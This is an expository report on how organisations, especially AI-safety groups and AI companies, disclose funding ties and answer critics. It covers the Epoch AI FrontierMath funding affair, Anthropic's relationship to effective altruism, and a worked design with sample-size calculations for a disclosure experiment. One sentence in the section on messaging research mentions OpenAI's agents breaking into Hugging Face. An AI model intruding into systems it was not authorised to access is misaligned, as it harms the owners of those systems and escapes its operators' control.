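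An apology helped the company's reputation recover better than the facts alone when the prosecutor had revealed the fraud, but it made no detectable difference when the company had revealed the fraud itself. Claeys and Cauberghe suggest that volunteering the news already shows that the company accepts responsibility. An organization whose lawyers forbid an apology for fear of lawsuits could therefore get much of the benefit by disclosing the problem first.

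With about 34 people reading each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from apologizing. In the pooled data of Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, speakers who went first gained a little more trust by explaining why. So wording still matters for speakers who go first, though probably less than for those who answer a critic.

This result need not contradict Kim and colleagues, even though fraud is a failure of integrity and the apology helped, because Claeys and Cauberghe compared an apology with a plain statement of facts and never tested a denial. A prosecutor's announcement is also closer to the accountancy board's guilty verdict than to office gossip. After a guilty verdict, Kim and colleagues' students preferred to hire the applicant who had apologized, so an apology is the better choice when the evidence is already public.

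### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A case from AI combines several of these strategies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, paid mathematicians to write very hard, unpublished problems for a test of AI models called FrontierMath. Epoch announced the test in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, which had commissioned the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25 percent, while earlier models had scored about 2 percent. Epoch then updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, but didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers.

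In January 2025, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* made the funding a public issue. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the post said that the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed hadn't known of OpenAI's involvement, even after the o3 announcement. They had signed secrecy agreements, and most believed that only Epoch would use the problems. On January 21, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI's critics had seized on the affair.

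Epoch's reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, mostly lists facts. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions except for 50 that Epoch was still finalizing, and for those it would get only the problems. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could name it publicly. Epoch had asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

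In Benoit's terms, Epoch's appeal to the permission clause is an attempt to evade responsibility by claiming a lack of control. It explains why Epoch didn't name the sponsor publicly, although Epoch had agreed to the clause. It doesn't explain why the mathematicians didn't know. Epoch conceded that the contract hadn't stopped it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor, so a reply that relied on the clause alone would have failed once someone read the contract.

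Epoch described its failure as poor communication, which is a failure of competence. Many readers probably saw a failure of integrity, since the mathematicians might have refused the work had they known. Outsiders can't tell whether Epoch forgot to tell the mathematicians or preferred not to. In Kim and colleagues' study, the applicant had filed the same tax return in every version, but students reacted very differently depending on whether they heard that the applicant had acted out of ignorance or on purpose. So an accused group has a strong reason to call its conduct a mistake, and readers have good reason to check whether it was.

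Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, also declined to defend the sponsor's result. According to The Decoder, he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the reserved problems. This was probably the most useful part of the reply, because it showed readers how far to trust the 25 percent score.

To correct this, Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose sponsors publicly. Some of the change is visible on its *Our Funding* page, which lists donations with dates and amounts, including nine grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022 totaling about $47.8 million. Critics of EA funding could use that total against Epoch, but they can't accuse it of hiding the money.

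The affair also shows the limits of disclosing only some of the facts before critics speak. Epoch named OpenAI in December, before the January criticism, but left out the ownership and the access to answers, the facts most likely to change how a reader judged the o3 score.

### Anthropic and effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders have a harder problem, because they have to explain a movement they used to be close to. The news agency AFP reports in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (published by eNCA, 2026) that many consider Dario Amodei a key figure in EA's early days and that he now distances himself from the movement. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading EA proponent who works at the company. In 2025 she told Wired that she didn't identify with the term and thought it was outdated.

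Critics have used much stronger words. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a White House memo accused the movement of putting shrimp before families. Forlini reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, September 2026) described an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

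Someone may reasonably leave a movement, or never have liked its name, but saying "I don't identify with it" doesn't answer critics' questions about relationships. Listeners can easily hear it as a denial of any connection, which would be false. In the AFP story, for example, the text says that Amodei distances himself from EA, while a photo caption on the same page says that he "denies any link".

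Amodei (2026) also leaves the movement out of his own account of his career. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* begins with his work as a biologist and his move into AI in 2014, and dates his first work on AI risk to 2016. His 2013 debate with Yudkowsky about superintelligence would have been better evidence against the charge that he invented the danger to sell products, but mentioning it would also have reminded readers of the circle he came from and now distances himself from.

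Carlsmith (2025) took the opposite approach in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a long post announcing his new job and discussing his years at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, where he had led a team that studied how much was at stake in advanced AI. He explained what he expected to do at Anthropic and said he had shown the post to both employers' communications staff. A critic can still argue that EA's largest funder and Anthropic are too close, but would have little left to expose about Carlsmith himself. He had much less at stake than a chief executive preparing to sell shares, and he was writing for readers who mostly knew the grantmaker.

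EA's defenders can also overstate their case. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. That may be true of the whole movement over its history. But by Jacobin's figures, in 2025 Coefficient Giving spent more than three times as much on long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, as on global health and development. A critic could use those figures to make Robinson's answer look evasive, so he would have done better to say which funders and years he meant.

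It isn't clear that the attacks on EA have worked. Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and says that concern seemed to have grown since the administration's campaign began. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had issued loud warnings at about the same time, so the poll can't show what effect the campaign had.

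### How Amodei handles the profit motive

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on slowing AI, on September 12, four days after Coxon resigned. He proposes that companies admit outside evaluators such as METR, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of AI, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He mentions profit early on, saying that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture regulators, and that the company has tried to put "prudence over profit".

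These statements describe profit as a danger for the industry and as a temptation that Anthropic has tried to resist. In his opening argument, Amodei doesn't say what Anthropic might gain from his proposal. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is true for all of them but matters most to the company in front.

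Critics supplied the missing part within days. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial races but notes that Anthropic is winning this one. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, was telling investors about a $30 trillion market, and had just had two consecutive profitable quarters. Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because it concerns whether the industry should regulate itself. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, is harsher, calling existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and the slowdown a "moat" against competitors. The 2013 record helps answer the marketing claim but not the moat claim.

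The planned share sale was already in the news, so a critic was almost certain to raise it. Under the decision rule, Amodei should have mentioned it first unless doing so would hurt him as much as having Karpf raise it. He could have written: "We lead this race and are about to sell shares. A slowdown that binds everyone could keep us in front, so people outside the industry should set the limits."

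The essay's best reply to the moat charge is Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators immediately, whether or not its rivals do. A company that wanted only to hold back its competitors would have less reason to bind itself first. The evaluators also give outsiders something to check, although redactions removed much of the evidence from the report METR later published on Anthropic.

In the November sequel, Amodei comes closer to answering. He concedes "a real tension", because leading gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and links to one of his own posts on X. An outside estimate of the lost revenue would be more convincing. Later that month, d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, still set the company's "pious claims" about preventing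 an AI apocalypse against its trillion-dollar share sale.

### What Fernhill could say about the publicity firm

The columnist's story combines a fact, that Fernhill shares a publicity firm with three similar groups, and an inference, that the groups are running one campaign. The director can't deny the fact, and she can deny the inference only if it's false. If it is, she could send this to the columnist and the committee's staff before the hearing:

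> It's true that the firm that books our interviews also works for three groups with similar views. We should have put that on our funding page, and we added it this morning. We didn't plan our testimony or our accident reports with the firm or with those groups. Our contract with the firm is on the same page.

She admits the omission was a mistake, corrects it, and denies the charge of coordination, citing a document that people can read. She doesn't apologize for hiring the firm, because there is nothing wrong with that. She leaves out the columnist's funders and Fernhill's good works, since neither would help a senator judge whether the groups had coordinated.

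Before sending it, she should ask the firm whether it timed her interviews to coincide with its other clients' interviews. Pirate Wires' sources alleged something similar about Coxon's announcement, and a publicist could easily do this without telling her. If the firm can't answer before the hearing, she should leave out the third sentence and tell the committee when she will have an answer.

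## Testing a disclosure on its audience

Fernhill's funding statement relies on experiments about politicians, defendants and drug companies. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which someone who warns about AI discloses a tie before a critic raises it. Several recent studies come close, and Fernhill could run the experiment itself for a few thousand dollars.

### Who delivers the warning

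The closest randomized test is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), in which 2,142 US adults read either a short text or nothing. The text came from a scientist or a news outlet, and said either that AI saves energy or that it uses as much as whole countries. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a news outlet. The messenger reliably affected only one of the many outcomes, interest in an AI-enabled fridge.

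This doesn't show that a speaker's interests are unimportant, because neither messenger declared any. The two messengers were also nearly the same, since the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that reacted to a script about AI risk. The July script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and both groups found the danger much more plausible. But the firm also made other changes to the script, such as admitting that the risk sounds like science fiction, and it didn't assign people to scripts at random.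 Conservatives may have distrusted the three men, or the break-in may be a better argument.

Other experiments vary what the warning says. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. The study predates the Hugging Face break-in, so the ranking may have changed. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments on that claim, with 10,800 people.

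The experiment most like the one Fernhill needs is about public health. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 US adults four real posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some posts were labeled as AI-generated or AI-edited, and others had no label or a denial. One group saw unlabeled posts and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had decided not to say so.

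People trusted the CDC half a point less, on a seven-point scale, when they found out afterward than when they saw the label from the start. But the label lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points, and people learned less from them. The paper reports a 17 percent loss of learning, but this seems to be a fall in the odds of a correct answer. People got about 79 percent of the answers right, so the share of correct answers probably fell by only about three percentage points.

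Because early disclosure hurt opinions of the message and late exposure hurt opinions of the messenger, a test has to measure both. Long and colleagues couldn't show how exposure affects opinions of the message, because participants had already rated the posts when they learned about the AI. For someone warning about a danger, the effect on the message matters more.

### What the laboratory studies leave open

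The experiments by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues have most of the limits common in this research. In all six, undergraduates read one passage about an invented man named Brian, who had committed a single past offense, and rated him immediately afterward.

Fernhill's situation differs from Brian's in nearly every respect. Nobody had an opinion of Brian beforehand, but people already have opinions about those who work on AI. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Researchers affiliated with the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the public also views AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because it doubts their prudence. If Fennis and Stroebe are right that candor helps distrusted companies most, the student experiments may understate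 how much disclosure helps an AI group. But critics of AI groups repeat their attacks for weeks, and no student read more than one attack on Brian. Larkspur will also pay Fernhill again next year, so its conflict will continue.

The students also rated only Brian himself, and not whether they believed anything he said.

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues left out a group that never heard of any offense, partly because they had little doubt that the offense would harm Brian's reputation. It is much less certain that a grant would harm Fernhill's. Some readers won't care who pays Fernhill, and others may take a large grant as a sign that somebody has checked its work.

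### Four groups

Suppose everyone in Fernhill's experiment reads the same one-page warning about AI accidents, which ends by recommending audits. A computer randomly assigns each person one of four versions.

| Group | What people read | Invented trust score, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | The warning | 60 |
| B | The warning, then an attack | 48 |
| C | The warning with the disclosure, then the same attack | 54 |
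| D | The warning with the disclosure | 57 |

The attack could be a paragraph by a columnist: "Fernhill gets most of its money from a foundation that campaigns for AI regulation, and it sells the audits it wants Congress to require. It says what its funder wants to hear." Groups B and C should read identical words, because otherwise a difference between their reactions could come from the wording rather than the speaker.

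In the invented scores, disclosing gains 6 points if the attack comes (C minus B) and costs 3 points if it doesn't (A minus D). If p is the chance of an attack, Fernhill gains from disclosing when

p > (A − D) / ((A − D) + (C − B)),

which here is 3 divided by 9, or 33 percent. The earlier decision rule would have given 25 percent, because it assumed that an attack does no further harm to a speaker who has disclosed. Here the attack still takes 3 points from that speaker (D minus C).

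Two more groups would be worth adding. One would read an unrelated text, to show whether the warning changes anyone's mind at all. *Preregistration* (2026), the plan for a 22,000-person experiment on trust in climate scientists, uses texts about neckties, baseball and dances for this purpose. The other group would read the disclosure and then a critic who calls it a tactic, because that criticism removed the benefit of disclosure among Dolnik and colleagues' jurors.

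Some people won't notice the disclosure. Students rated on a nine-point scale whether Brian had publicly admitted the donation. Their average answer was only 6.00 when he revealed it himself and 4.28 when the committee did. Fernhill should ask a similar question but shouldn't drop the people who get it wrong. Careful readers are more likely to get it right, so dropping the others would leave groups that differ in more than what they read. The climate researchers avoid this problem by screening out inattentive people before assigning anyone to a group.

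### What to ask, and when

The questionnaire should ask separately how much respondents trust Fernhill, how biased they think it is, whether they believe the danger is real, and whether they support the audit law. The Annenberg researchers' rubric already has a separate item for unbiasedness.

Yes-or-no questions about the danger would be of little use because most people already agree. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. It's better to ask respondents what percentage chance they give a catastrophe, and whether they support the particular audits Fernhill proposes, given what those audits would cost.

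Fernhill should also ask the test audience, "Would Fernhill earn more money if this law passed?" If people who read the disclosure trust Fernhill more but can't answer this correctly, the disclosure has raised their trust without helping them understand Fernhill's financial interest.

People should report their party and their trust in AI researchers before they read anything, because the attack could change their answers about trust. They should then answer the main questions immediately and again about four weeks later. By then, they may have forgotten the columnist's attack but still remember the warning, much as Hovland and Weiss's readers lost track of their sources. Belief in the danger could then recover even without disclosure, and disclosing first would matter less than the immediate answers suggest.

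Some people won't answer the second questionnaire. The climate researchers plan a follow-up after one week and allow for a return rate as low as 60 percent. If the attack leads distrustful readers in group B to drop out, those who remain will make Fernhill look more trusted than it is. Fernhill can check whether the groups lost different numbers or kinds of people, then give extra weight to remaining respondents who resemble those who left. This corrects only for differences that the first questionnaire recorded.

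### How many people

In the pooled data of Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, going first raised trust by r = .13. As a gap in standard deviations, d, this is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.26 / 0.99 ≈ 0.26.

The number of people needed in each group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / 0.0676 ≈ 232.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80 percent power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of this size. Four groups would need about 930 people. With 40 people per group, as in the main experiment on Brian, the effect would have to be about 0.63 for the same power.

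The figure of 0.26 is probably cautious. The pooled test statistic of 6.97, with about 360 students hearing each version, implies a gap of about 0.5, which would require only 63 people per group. But a legal grant will probably provoke a weaker reaction than a prohibited donation, so Fernhill should plan for the smaller effect.

Fernhill will probably need more people to detect a change in belief in the danger than a change in trust. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), a message corrected misperceptions about how much scientists agree (d = 0.47) but increased belief in climate change only slightly. If disclosing first changed belief in AI risk by d = 0.10, Fernhill would need almost seven times as many people as for trust, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of d.

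Differences between political groups are harder still to detect. Suppose each group in the test is half Democrats and half Republicans. Each party's gain from disclosure is then estimated from half as many people, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one party's gain from the other's doubles the variance again, so detecting a difference of 0.26 between the parties takes four times as many people as detecting an overall gain of 0.26. The real difference is likely to be smaller. If the gain were 0.33 for one party and 0.20 for the other, the difference would be 0.13. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people again, or 16 times as many as detecting the overall gain.

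| What the experiment should detect | d | People per group | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in trust, measured at once | 0.26 | 230 | 930 |
| The same gain weeks later, if 60 percent return | 0.26 | 390 | 1,550 |
| The smallest effect the climate researchers want to find | 0.15 | 700 | 2,790 |
| A change in belief | 0.10 | 1,570 | 6,270 |
| A party difference as large as the average gain | 0.26 | 930 | 3,710 |
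| A party difference half as large | 0.13 | 3,710 | 14,850 |

Long and colleagues paid each participant $2. At that rate, paying participants would cost Fernhill about $1,900 for the top row and nearly $30,000 for the bottom row, before the survey company's fees.

The most suspicious readers are a minority, so a general sample must be large to include enough of them. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll in which 26 percent of Americans thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. In an experiment with 232 people per group, only about 60 in each would hold that view, too few to detect an effect much smaller than d = 0.5. If Fernhill mainly wants to know how these people react, it should recruit them specifically.

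Before collecting any data, Fernhill should publish which comparison will decide whether disclosure worked, for example trust immediately after reading in group C against group B. With four measures, two dates and two parties, it could compare those groups in 16 ways. If disclosure had no effect and the 16 results were independent, there would be a 56 percent chance that at least one looked reliable.

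The director also has to decide what she would do with each result. Fernhill has to disclose the Larkspur grant anyway, so a loss of trust in group D isn't a reason to remove it from the website. She can use the experiment to estimate how much support she will lose and to decide whether the wording is worth more work. If it is, she could test two versions of the statement, one with an explanation of how Fernhill drew up its list. In the pooled data, an explanation added about half as much trust as going first, which is roughly d = 0.14 on the same cautious scale. She would need about 800 people to read each version to detect an effect of that size.
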